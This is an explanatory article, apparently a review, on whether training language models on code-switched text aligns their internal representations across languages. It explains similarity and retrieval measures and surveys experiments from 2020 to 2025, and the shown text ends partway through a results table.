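# Does training on code-switched text align a language model's internal representations across languages?

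## What alignment across languages means and how it is measured

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation, document or sentence. Bilingual speakers do it routinely. Researchers imitate it to train language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. They take text in one language, replace some of its words or sentences with translations into another, and train a model on the mixture.

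They want such a technique because training data is lopsided. Most large models learn mainly from English, and many languages have few or no labelled examples of the tasks people want done. Developers therefore depend on cross-lingual transfer: a model learns a task from English examples and then, with luck, performs it in Swahili or Kazakh as well. A plausible way to get more transfer is to make the model handle a given meaning in the same way whatever language it comes in. Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations inside the model. ("Alignment" has a second, unrelated use in AI, for whether a system behaves as its developers intend.)

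This reasoning contains two separate claims. The first is that code-switched training raises cross-lingual alignment. The second is that higher alignment improves the transfer of skills, such as labelling parts of speech, and of tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. An experiment can confirm either claim without testing the other.

Similarity between two languages' representations is probably an imperfect predictor of how well a model transfers a task between them. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) points out that a classifier on top of a model receives the whole representation, hundreds of numbers, and can learn to give weight to those that matter for its task and little to those that mark the language. Transfer can therefore succeed even when the languages' overall representations are far apart. Representations can also become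 more similar in ways that a given task never uses, in which case transfer may not improve. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) describes the usual similarity scores as only loosely correlated with task performance, particularly when the model has to generate text.

### What the mixed text looks like

Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar of a mixed text the matrix language, and the language of the insertions the embedded language. In word-level switching, single words or short phrases change language within a sentence. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Their English source sentence "Rondo is a town in the US state of Arkansas" becomes "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas" in the mixed version. English is the matrix language here, and Dutch is the embedded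 language, used for "village" and "the US state".

Sentence-level switching keeps each sentence in one language but changes language between sentences. An example from the same corpus is "Iemand voor schut zetten. To put someone to shame is to insult someone." The source document was entirely in Dutch, and only its second sentence was translated into English.

Both examples are synthetic, as is nearly all the mixed text in controlled experiments. Rooryck and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the text. They asked it to put roughly 25 to 45 per cent of the content words in the embedded language for word-level mixing, and about half of the sentences for sentence-level mixing. The older and cheaper method is to replace words using a bilingual dictionary. In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer on Multilingual Language Models*, Ji, Wang and colleagues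 (2023) replaced each token of their English training examples with a probability of 50 per cent. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) aimed to replace about 10 per cent of tokens overall, at random positions for some models and only at nouns, verbs and adjectives for others.

Dictionary lookup doesn't use context, so the word for a river bank may appear in a sentence about money. "Code-switched training" therefore covers text of varying quality, from fluent bilingual prose to English with foreign nouns dropped in. Differences in results may come from the text as much as from the languages.

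### From tokens to a sentence vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the surrounding tokens, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden representation, called "hidden" because it is an intermediate result that users never see. The models of Rooryck and colleagues have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

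Most comparisons across languages concern sentences, so researchers need one vector per sentence. The common recipe is mean pooling: add up the token vectors at the chosen layer and divide by their number. For a sentence of $T$ tokens with vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$,

$$x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t .$$

Measuring alignment also requires sentences with known translations. The usual source is FLORES, a collection of sentences from Wikimedia sites with human-checked translations in about two hundred languages. Running the model on $n$ of these sentences in language $A$ and on their translations in language $B$ gives vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, where $y_i$ is the vector for the translation of sentence $i$. The measures below all compare these two lists.

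### The measures

**Cosine similarity** is the basic ingredient of most of them. It depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$s_{ij}=\cos(x_i,y_j)=\frac{x_i\cdot y_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The numbers $s_{ij}$ form a grid with the true translation pairs on the diagonal and the mismatched pairs everywhere else. The average of the diagonal is the simplest alignment score and also the easiest to misinterpret.

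**The cosine gap** corrects the average by subtracting what mismatched pairs get:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii}-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_{ij}.$$

Studies differ in the baseline they subtract. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, use the mean over all $n^2$ pairs, including the true ones. This multiplies the gap by $(n-1)/n$, a negligible reduction with their 1,012 sentences. Rooryck and colleagues pair each sentence with one fixed wrong partner, chosen at random, and average over those pairs.

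**Retrieval accuracy**, or precision at 1 (P@1), is the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation:

$$\mathrm{P@1}_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_j s_{ij}=i\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score from $A$ to $B$ can differ from the score from $B$ to $A$, and many studies average the two. Only the order of the similarities counts here. A translation that wins by 0.001 scores the same as one that wins by 0.5, and a translation in second place scores the same as one in last place.

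**CSLS**, short for cross-domain similarity local scaling, is a repair for a known defect of nearest-neighbour search. In spaces with many dimensions a few vectors tend to be close to almost everything. These "hubs" turn up as the nearest neighbour of many unrelated sentences and push out the right answers. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced a corrected similarity, originally for matching words between languages:

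$$c_{ij}=2s_{ij}-r_B(i)-r_A(j).$$

Here $r_B(i)$ is the mean cosine between sentence $i$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in language $B$, and $r_A(j)$ is the mean cosine between candidate $j$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in language $A$. The usual setting is $k=10$. A hub has a high $r_A(j)$, which lowers its score. When the search runs from $A$ to $B$, $r_B(i)$ is the same for every candidate, so only $r_A(j)$ corrects the ranking. Rooryck and colleagues rank candidates by $c_{ij}$ and then compute P@1. Idris and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the average of $c_{ii}$ over the translation pairs.

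**MEXA** comes from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, who wanted to estimate how well mainly English models cope with other languages. A translation pair counts only if its cosine beats every other entry in both its row and its column:

$$\mathrm{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\!\left[s_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{s_{ij},s_{ji}\}\right].$$

In effect, a sentence and its translation must be each other's closest match, and one of the two is always in English. Chance adds little to the score. In a random grid, a diagonal entry is the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column with probability $1/(2n-1)$, and Kargaran and colleagues calculate that with 100 sentences the chance of a score of 0.05 or more is about 0.00016.

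**The distance between language centroids** ignores individual sentences. A language's centroid is the mean of its sentence vectors, and the distance is the length of the difference:

$$\mu_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i,\qquad d(A,B)=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert .$$

Cosine distance between the two means would also work, but its values are not comparable with these. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) explains that function words and other features that recur throughout a language dominate its mean, while content that varies from sentence to sentence averages out. The mean, or centroid, therefore roughly identifies the language. Researchers in this area often subtract one group's mean from another's. For example, the refusal direction in work on harmful requests is also a difference of means.

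**Linear CKA**, or centered kernel alignment, is a comparison of overall shape. Stack the vectors of the two languages as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the column means to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert\tilde X^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Compute how similar each sentence is to every other sentence within language $A$, do the same within language $B$, and take the cosine between the two resulting tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when sentences that are neighbours in one language have translations that are neighbours in the other.

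That calculation never compares a sentence with its own translation. CKA and centroid distance can both be perfect even when translations are not close together. Suppose four English sentences have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their translations have the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The two sets have the same internal layout, so CKA is 1. Both centroids are at the origin, so the distance between them is 0. Yet the nearest neighbour of every English sentence is a wrong translation, so P@1 is 0 of 4.

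Studies also use CKA in two ways that are easy to confuse. Rooryck and colleagues and Idris and colleagues compute it between two languages inside one model, where a higher value means that the languages are organised more alike. Huang and colleagues compute it between two models on sentences of one language, comparing a model trained on mixed text with its ordinary counterpart. A low value there means that mixing changed how the model arranges, say, its Chinese sentences, but it does not show whether Chinese moved towards English or away from it.

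### Three sentences, before and after training

This invented example uses three sentences and their translations to show how the measures can disagree. Before training, each translation pair has a cosine similarity of 0.50 and each mismatched pair has 0.30. The grid below shows the similarities after training, with the translation pairs on the diagonal.

| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 |
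|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.78 | **0.80** | 0.83 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.76 | 0.79 | **0.80** |

Training raised the mean similarity of translations from 0.50 to 0.80, which is a large gain if we look only at the diagonal, but it raised the similarity of mismatched pairs even more, from 0.30 to an average of 0.79. Sentence 1 is now closest to translation 2, sentence 2 is closest to translation 3, and only sentence 3 is still closest to its own translation.

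| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of translation pairs | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean cosine of mismatched pairs | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Cosine gap | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| P@1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| P@1 with CSLS, k = 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| MEXA | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

CSLS does not fix these errors. With $k=1$, the term $r_A(j)$ is the largest entry in each column: 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83. For sentence 1, the corrected scores are −0.02 for its own translation, 0.00 for translation 2 and −0.15 for translation 3, so translation 2 still ranks first. The formula doubles translation 2's original lead of 0.02 but penalizes it by only 0.02 more than the correct translation. Sentence 2 scores −0.07, −0.05 and 0.00, so translation 3 still ranks above the correct translation. The correction works when one candidate ranks first for many different sentences, but here the errors fall on different candidates.

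MEXA drops to zero because of sentence 3. Sentence 3 is closer to its own translation than to any other, but translation 3 is closer to sentence 2 (0.83) than to sentence 3 (0.80), so the column condition fails.

In Huang and colleagues' English–Chinese models, the vectors of word translations became more similar, but so did those of random word pairs, and sentence retrieval got worse. Measuring only the average similarity of translations would have made the word-level change look like an improvement.

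### Vectors in a narrow cone

Unrelated sentences can have a cosine of 0.79 because the vectors in most language models lie within a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy. Ji and colleagues measure it as the mean cosine between randomly chosen representations, which would be close to zero if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions.

Crowding raises cosine scores and narrows the gap between translations and unrelated sentences. Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a common part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two sentences whose individual parts have cosine 0 then have an overall cosine of 4/5 = 0.80, while a translation pair whose individual parts have cosine 0.50 gets (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90. The common part has reduced the gap from 0.50 to 0.10. The translation still ranks first, so retrieval is unaffected.

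Real models behave much like this. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, examined two models that take both images and text, using 4,146 image descriptions in ten languages besides English. In InternVL3.5-14B, mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of 0.65, and the gap between matched and mismatched pairs was 0.18. When they subtracted each language's centroid from its vectors, the mismatched cosine fell to almost zero and the gap grew to 0.66. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.69. Retrieval on the same material was nearly perfect in both models, at about 0.99 and 0.98, so anyone who didn't know how crowded Qwen3-VL-8B's vectors were would mistake its original gap of 0.09 for poor alignment.

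The degree of crowding also varies between languages within one model, so average raw cosine is a bad way to rank languages. Kargaran and colleagues computed the mean cosine with English for translations and for non-translations in each of 116 languages. Languages with a high mean for translations mostly had a high mean for non-translations too. The correlation between the two means was 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B.

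Centring the vectors for measurement leaves the model unchanged, but removing the offsets from the model itself can change its output. When Zheng and colleagues pushed InternVL's hidden states at an intermediate layer towards the English centroid by 0.3 per cent of their length, every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese response came out in English. The offset between centroids evidently helps determine which language the model writes in. Researchers usually treat a smaller distance between centroids as better alignment, but a model with no distance between them might have trouble answering in the language of the question.

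### Strong and weak alignment

The measures above are practical stand-ins for a property, and there is more than one way to state the property. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, give two formal definitions. Strong alignment requires translations to be closer than non-translations by a margin. Take a text $x$, an equivalent $x'$ in the other language and a non-equivalent $x''$, and write $f$ for the model's mapping from texts to vectors. The model is strongly aligned, with margin $\delta$ and error rate $\epsilon$, if

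$$\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x'))\;\geq\;\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x''))+\delta$$

holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over random choices of the texts. In the three-sentence example there are six comparisons between a translation and a wrong candidate. Before training the translation wins all six, by 0.20 each time. Afterwards it wins four of the six, and never by more than 0.05.

Weak alignment drops the division into equivalent and non-equivalent. It uses a graded score $\sigma(x,x')$ for how related two texts are, running from 1 for perfect translations down to about −1 for opposites, and requires the similarity of the vectors to rise with it:

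$$\mathrm{Corr}\big[\sigma(x,x'),\ \mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x'))\big]\geq\rho .$$

Under this definition, a French sentence about dogs should be closer to an English sentence about wolves than to an English sentence about tax law, even though neither is a translation of it. This requirement is sensible, but FLORES cannot test it directly because it contains translations of the same sentences but no ratings of how closely different sentences are related.

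Much of the literature follows an older pair of definitions for the same two terms. As Hämmerl and colleagues describe them, weak alignment means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Strong alignment means that the translation is also closer than any other sentence in the sentence's own language. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates the difference with single words. Under weak alignment, the nearest English word to the French "rapide" is "fast", but the French "lent", which means "slow", may be nearer still, which strong alignment rules out. P@1 in its usual form tests weak alignment in this older sense.

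The older strong version is much harder to reach because the two languages can have different centroids. In the earlier example, the vectors had a common part of length 2. If each language instead has its own common part of that length, at right angles to the other's, a translation pair with individual similarity 0.50 has a cosine of only 0.5/5 = 0.10. Unrelated sentences in the other language have a cosine of 0, so the translation still ranks first among them, but unrelated sentences in the same language have a cosine of 0.80 and rank far above it. Searching only the other language would therefore give a perfect P@1 even though the two languages occupied entirely separate regions. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) warns of this and searches both languages at once for that reason.

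### How layer, pooling and candidates alter the score

A model's alignment score depends on which layer is measured, how the sentence vectors are made, and which sentences are used. Changing any one of these can change the score a good deal, even when the model stays the same.

Alignment varies across a model's layers because the layers have different functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues found that vectors cluster by language at the input and again at the last layer, while most languages mix together in the middle layers. A study that measures alignment at the last layer of such a model will therefore find less of it than one that uses the middle layers. The result also depends on how the layer scores are combined. Gemma 2 9B scores higher than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B when MEXA scores on FLORES are averaged over all layers (0.51 against 0.41), but lower when only each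 model's best layer is counted (0.72 against 0.77).

Studies measure alignment at different layers. Idris and colleagues use the final layer, Veitsman and colleagues measure retrieval at the eighth of twelve, and Rooryck and colleagues average P@1 over layers 6 to 11. For the cosine gap, CKA and centroid distance, Rooryck and colleagues compare both kinds of model at the layer where the code-switched model retrieves best, which if anything favours that model. This matters little for their main result, because their code-switched models retrieve translations more accurately at every layer.

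Pooling matters most in models that process text from left to right, as nearly all text generators do. In these models, each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The first token's vector therefore has no information about the rest of the sentence, yet a plain average gives it as much weight as the last. Kargaran and colleagues weight each token by its position, so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Using only the final token's vector proved unreliable on Bible verses. Exact verses appear in about 92 times as many documents in one large training corpus as FLORES sentences do, and Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the last vector of a memorised verse mostly encodes the next word.

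The choice of sentences also affects the score. Llama 3.1 8B has an average MEXA score of 0.40 on FLORES and 0.21 on the Bible, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of languages. Some of the drop comes from the Bible text's old spelling and its Arabic vowel marks, which modern writing omits.

P@1 also depends on the number of candidates. In the three-sentence grid, removing translation 2 makes sentence 1's own translation its closest match again, though no vector has changed. Adding candidates makes retrieval harder. Suppose a model is strongly aligned in the sense of Veitsman and colleagues with an error rate of 1 per cent, meaning that a translation beats a randomly chosen wrong candidate 99 times in 100. Against two wrong candidates, it comes first about 98 per cent of the time. Against the 996 wrong candidates in the retrieval test of Rooryck and colleagues, it would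 come first about once in 22,000 attempts if the errors were independent. Actual scores are far higher because real errors are not independent, and a few difficult sentences account for many of them. Still, a P@1 of 60 per cent among a thousand candidates is a much stronger result than 60 per cent among ten.

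## Word replacement in multilingual encoders, 2020 to 2024

The claim that mixed text aligns languages developed in work on multilingual encoders, which turn text into vectors for a classifier rather than generating text. Researchers usually used mBERT, a 12-layer model that Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. To get cross-lingual transfer, they trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on labelled English examples of a task.

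Transfer between languages worked better than many people expected, and one explanation was that languages share "anchor points", identical strings such as "DNA" or "Paris" that mean the same thing everywhere. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by training encoders on pairs of languages. Removing every anchor point lowered the models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another by only about one point. Wu and colleagues also created extra anchors by replacing up to 15 per cent of the words with dictionary translations. Accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.3 to 72.1 per cent, but in French only from 73.6 to 74.0. Shared words evidently aren't necessary for transfer, though adding some may help distant languages. The anchor experiments measured only task scores, so they don't show how the extra anchors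 changed the vectors.

### Why replacement should pull vectors together

*Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of word replacement. The English training sentence "All the services were great" is labelled "positive". A program uses dictionaries to replace "the" with the French "les" and "were" with the German "waren", producing "All les services waren great". The label stays "positive", and fine-tuning penalises the model if it gives the mixed sentence any other label. An easy way for the model to label both versions correctly is to treat "waren" as it treats "were". Over thousands of sentences, the vectors of words and their translations should move closer together, and a sentence entirely in German should end up near its English equivalent.

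Lin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Leveraging Alignment Information*, applied similar reasoning to translation models. They replaced each common source word with a translation 30 per cent of the time, so that words from several languages would appear in the same context and acquire similar representations.

The weak step is the one from equal outputs to equal vectors. A classifier multiplies the sentence vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, so a mixed sentence with vector $h'$ gets exactly the same output whenever

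$$W(h-h')=0 .$$

In mBERT, $h$ has 768 numbers. If the task has 12 labels, $h'$ can differ from $h$ in at least 756 independent directions without changing the answer. Training on labels may well bring two languages together in the few directions that the task uses, but the objective doesn't require it to do so in the rest.

### CoSDA-ML and its one plot

*CoSDA-ML* (Qin, Ni and colleagues, 2020) turned the argument into a method that many later studies reused. It needs dictionaries but no translated sentences. For each batch of English training examples, the program randomly picks some sentences, some words in each, and a language for each word. It then replaces each word with a dictionary translation, choosing any one if several are listed, so a single sentence can end up with Chinese, German and French words. The program makes new replacements for every batch, so a sentence recurs in different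 versions with the same label.

Qin and colleagues give an intuition for why their method should align languages. The original word and its replacement have similar contexts, so training should give them similar vectors. Their direct evidence is a single t-SNE plot of sentence vectors, made from 100 sentences for each of three intents (an intent is what the user wants, such as setting an alarm). t-SNE reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. The languages barely overlapped in the vectors from mBERT but did overlap in those from the model fine-tuned on mixed text, so Qin and colleagues concluded that their method had aligned them.

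The t-SNE plot is weak evidence of alignment. Distances between groups in such a plot have no reliable meaning, and no alignment score is reported with it. Sentences in a group share an intent but need not be translations of each other, so "wake me at six" next to a Spanish request for a Friday alarm counts as success. The plotted vector is also the classifier's input, and fine-tuning pushes the vectors of sentences with the same intent together. If the model now recognises intents in Thai, Thai sentences have to fall on the correct side of the classifier's boundaries. The plot may therefore show little more than the improvement in accuracy.

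Elsewhere Qin and colleagues infer alignment from task scores. Making new mixtures for every batch worked better than making them once. For Thai, the score for picking out details such as times and places rose from 28.1 to 37.3, and they attribute the gain to the changing mixtures bringing more word representations together. But changing mixtures also pair more foreign words with correct labels. A model trained on sentences that contain the German "Wecker" and are labelled as alarm requests can use the word as a cue, however far its vector is from that of "alarm". Another of their experiments makes this second explanation more plausible, because the method also helped an older type of network with no multilingual pretraining, which had to learn its foreign vocabulary from the mixed examples.

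A year later the alignment effect was still an intuition. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, use that very word when they explain why replaced words should help align the vector space. Their own contribution was an extra training term that compares the model's predicted probabilities for an original example, $p$, with those for its altered version, $p'$:

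$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\Vert\,p).$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The term explicitly penalizes differences between outputs, but it still constrains only the predictions, so the vectors can differ in any way that doesn't affect them. In question answering, where the model marks the start and end of an answer in a passage, the term was applied only at positions where the word had not changed, so it never compared a replaced word with its original.

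Other researchers added training objectives that act directly on the model's vectors. *GL-CLeF* (2022) starts from mixed data of the CoSDA-ML kind and adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the model when matching items are closer together than mismatched ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners*, argue that existing methods neglect the relation between a sentence and its mixed version, and they align the two explicitly. Maimaiti, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Cross-lingual Representation for Semantic Retrieval with Code-switching*, combine replacement with a loss that pulls customers' questions towards their matching entries in a help database. These additions make it harder to check whether training on mixed text aligns representations, because any alignment in the finished model could come from the added loss.

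### When replacement hurts

The first serious complication came from tasks that label every word. Feng, Li and Koehn (2022), in *Toward the Limitation of Code-Switching in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, replaced 15 per cent of the words in English training text and tested mBERT in more than 30 languages. Compared with training on unmodified English text, replacement lowered the average score by 0.14 points for labelling parts of speech and by 1.31 points for labelling names of people, places and organisations. They varied the amount of replacement only for parts of speech, where more replacement made the results worse.

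Part of the problem is that a word's label may no longer be correct after the word is replaced. In the paper's own example, the English verb "experience" becomes the Hindi "anubhav", a noun that needs a form of "to do" after it to work as a verb, but the training label is still "verb". This kind of error would matter much less if the task were to judge whether a whole review is positive.

Feng and colleagues blame incoherent representations. They took the token vectors at the sixth layer and plotted each token's position along the direction of greatest variation. In two training sentences, the foreign words lay well apart from the English words around them. To fix this, they replaced each foreign word's vector in the lower six layers with a weighted average of the vectors from the original English sentence. The foreign words then sat among the English ones, as expected, since an average always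 lies among the points it averages. More interestingly, the tokens of ordinary German, Chinese and Hindi test sentences also moved closer together, although the averaging was switched off during testing. But the plots show only how spread out the tokens of one sentence are, not how close the sentence is to its translation, and vectors crowding into a narrower cone would produce the same picture.

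Li and colleagues assumed that too much replacement damages transfer, so they proposed increasing it gradually. Their method first estimates how much each word contributes to the model's prediction. It then replaces the least important words first and raises the share of replaced words in steps, mixing in examples from earlier stages so that the model doesn't forget them. They hoped that pairs learned early, such as "the" and "les", would help the model learn harder ones.

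On a paraphrase test in six languages, this easy-to-hard schedule scored 86.3 per cent, against 84.8 for random replacement. The reverse order scored 85.7. Starting with easy words therefore accounts for only about 0.6 of the 1.5-point gain, which counts somewhat against the foothold theory.

The evidence about representations is again a t-SNE plot, in which seven languages overlap after progressive training but not after English-only training. The plot omits random replacement, so it cannot show whether the overlap comes from the progressive schedule or from mixing languages at all. Li and colleagues also compare the vectors of a few example words with those of their translations. For "specific" and "also", the similarity was low without mixed text and with random replacement, and higher only with the progressive method. Two words are weak evidence, but ordinary code-switching did not give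 them the alignment that was supposed to explain its success.

Studies disagree on how many words to replace. *Incorporating Lexical and Syntactic Knowledge for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2024) reports that scores rise with the share of replaced words, both on the same paraphrase dataset and on requests to digital assistants. Maimaiti and colleagues got their best results at 10 per cent. The type of label probably explains some of this difference, since a sentence can keep its overall meaning through many clumsy substitutions that would ruin its grammar. All of these results are task scores, so they do not establish how much replacement is best for alignment.

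### Two studies of search ranking

Search is a sharper test because a search engine has to match texts by meaning. Two studies seem to contradict each other. Litschko, Artemova and Plank (2023), in *Boosting Zero-shot Cross-lingual Retrieval by Training on Artificially Code-Switched Data*, report a gain of 5.1 points when queries and documents are in different languages. Do, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *ContrastiveMix*, find that plain mixing makes search worse. Both studies use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which scores each query 1 if the first relevant result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores and multiplies by 100. MRR@10 counts only the first ten results, and MRR@100 the first hundred.

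| | Litschko and colleagues | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the model reads | Query and document together, producing one relevance score | Query and passage separately, producing one vector each |
| Replacement in training | About half of the words in queries and documents | Half of the words in a fifth of queries and passages |
| Query and document in the same language | 25.5 → 25.8 (MRR@10) | 42.1 → 40.6 (MRR@100) |
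| Query and document in different languages | 15.7 → 20.8 (MRR@10) | Not tested |

Most of the contradiction comes from differences between the tests. The large gain occurred only across languages, which Do and colleagues did not test. Within one language, Litschko and colleagues found that the version in the table changed the scores very little, and that a version with a dictionary made from Wikipedia titles lowered the Arabic score from 23.9 to 20.5.

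Litschko and colleagues attribute their gain to less reliance on keyword matching, rather than to alignment. A model trained on English queries and English documents learns that a shared keyword is a strong sign of relevance, which is useless when the query is in Arabic and the document in Italian. Replacing words removed about 31 per cent of the overlapping tokens from a sample of their training pairs, so the model had to rely more on other evidence. The results fit this explanation. In tests with several languages, queries that shared no tokens with their relevant documents gained between 3.3 and 6.8 points, while those that shared more than three changed by between −0.5 and +1.4. If the explanation is right, training on mixed-language text should do little for search within one language, where keywords remain useful, and might do some harm.

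The architecture plausibly explains why Do and colleagues found a clear loss and not merely no gain. A model that processes both texts together can compare them word by word. Theirs must compress a whole passage into one vector without access to the query, and odd words disturb that vector. In mBERT, the mean cosine similarity between an English text and its mixed version was 0.944 for queries but 0.867 for the longer passages. Mixing only the passages did the most harm, giving a score of 39.3, while mixing only the queries gave 41.9, about the same as no mixing. Neither study tried both architectures on the same data, so this explanation remains a guess.

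Do and colleagues also examined alignment using UMAP, a plotting method similar to t-SNE. In a model trained on plain mixing with Korean replacements, English and Korean queries overlapped, but passages stayed in separate clusters. The Korean search score went from 36.4 to 35.9, which was not a statistically significant change. When they instead trained on English and added a loss that pulled each English query towards its mixed version, the queries overlapped again and the score rose to 38.4. The query overlap looked similar in both models, but only the second improved at Korean search. Either the plots are too coarse to show the alignment that matters, or aligning the queries is not enough to improve search.

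### What nobody had isolated

Qin, Li, Feng, Do and their colleagues relied on two-dimensional plots, a few example words, or average similarities without a baseline of mismatched pairs. None of these can rule out that all the vectors moved closer together. The obvious experiment would have been to train the same model with and without word replacement and compare retrieval accuracy, as Rooryck and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did with small models in 2026.

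These four studies also mixed languages while training on a labelled task, so even a properly measured gain in alignment could have come from the labels. Separating the effect of mixing from that of the labels requires training on mixed text without task labels, preferably during pretraining, when the model first learns its languages. It was also unclear whether any effect would extend from encoders to models that generate text, or from dictionary swaps to fluent bilingual writing, in which the foreign words fit the sentence.

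## Adding and removing mixed text in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

When languages are mixed during pretraining, task labels don't affect the comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter text generators from scratch on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million tokens of Chinese. With 100 times as much English as Chinese, a model can learn only a limited amount from the Chinese text, so anything it carries over from English should be easy to notice. Wang and colleagues first removed the mixed text already in their web pages, then added mixed text of their own.

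### Mixed text already on the web

They sorted natural code-switching by whether it affects words or whole sentences, and by whether the original wording is kept. In annotation, a translation follows the original, usually in brackets, while in replacement only the foreign version appears. The percentages below are shares of the mixed passages in their English corpus, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

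| | Annotation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Burning Firecrackers (放鞭炮)": 43% | An English vocabulary exercise that lists the words for "razor" and "mirror" in Chinese: 19% |
| Sentences | An English sentence followed by its Chinese translation in brackets: about 10% | A Chinese sentence between two English ones: about 10% |

The remaining 19 per cent were mostly nonsense or Japanese characters. Only 0.4 per cent of the English documents contained switching into Chinese, but about 51 per cent of the Chinese documents contained English. In the Chinese corpus, sentence-level switching made up 3 per cent of the mixed passages. Replaced words were more common there than annotated ones, because Chinese writers often leave names and technical terms such as "Microsoft" and "CAR-T" in English. A single such word is enough for a Chinese document to count as code-switched.

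Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found stretches of text in two languages in 1.4 per cent of the training instances for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They read 100 of the English–French cases, and only 10 showed speakers switching languages in conversation. Another 21 were names or titles cited in the original language, and 24 were unrelated texts on the same page.

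### Taking the mixed documents out

For the removal experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced every document that contained code-switching with an unmixed one from the same source. They then measured three things in Chinese. One was accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and ARC-Easy (school science). Another was MEXA, the share of sentences that are mutual closest matches with their English translations. The third was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

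$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training data | Chinese perplexity | MEXA | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 0.66 | 36.9 |
| Control: same new documents, mixed ones kept | 40.5 | 0.66 | 37.9 |
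| Mixed documents replaced | 66.0 | 0.43 | 32.8 |

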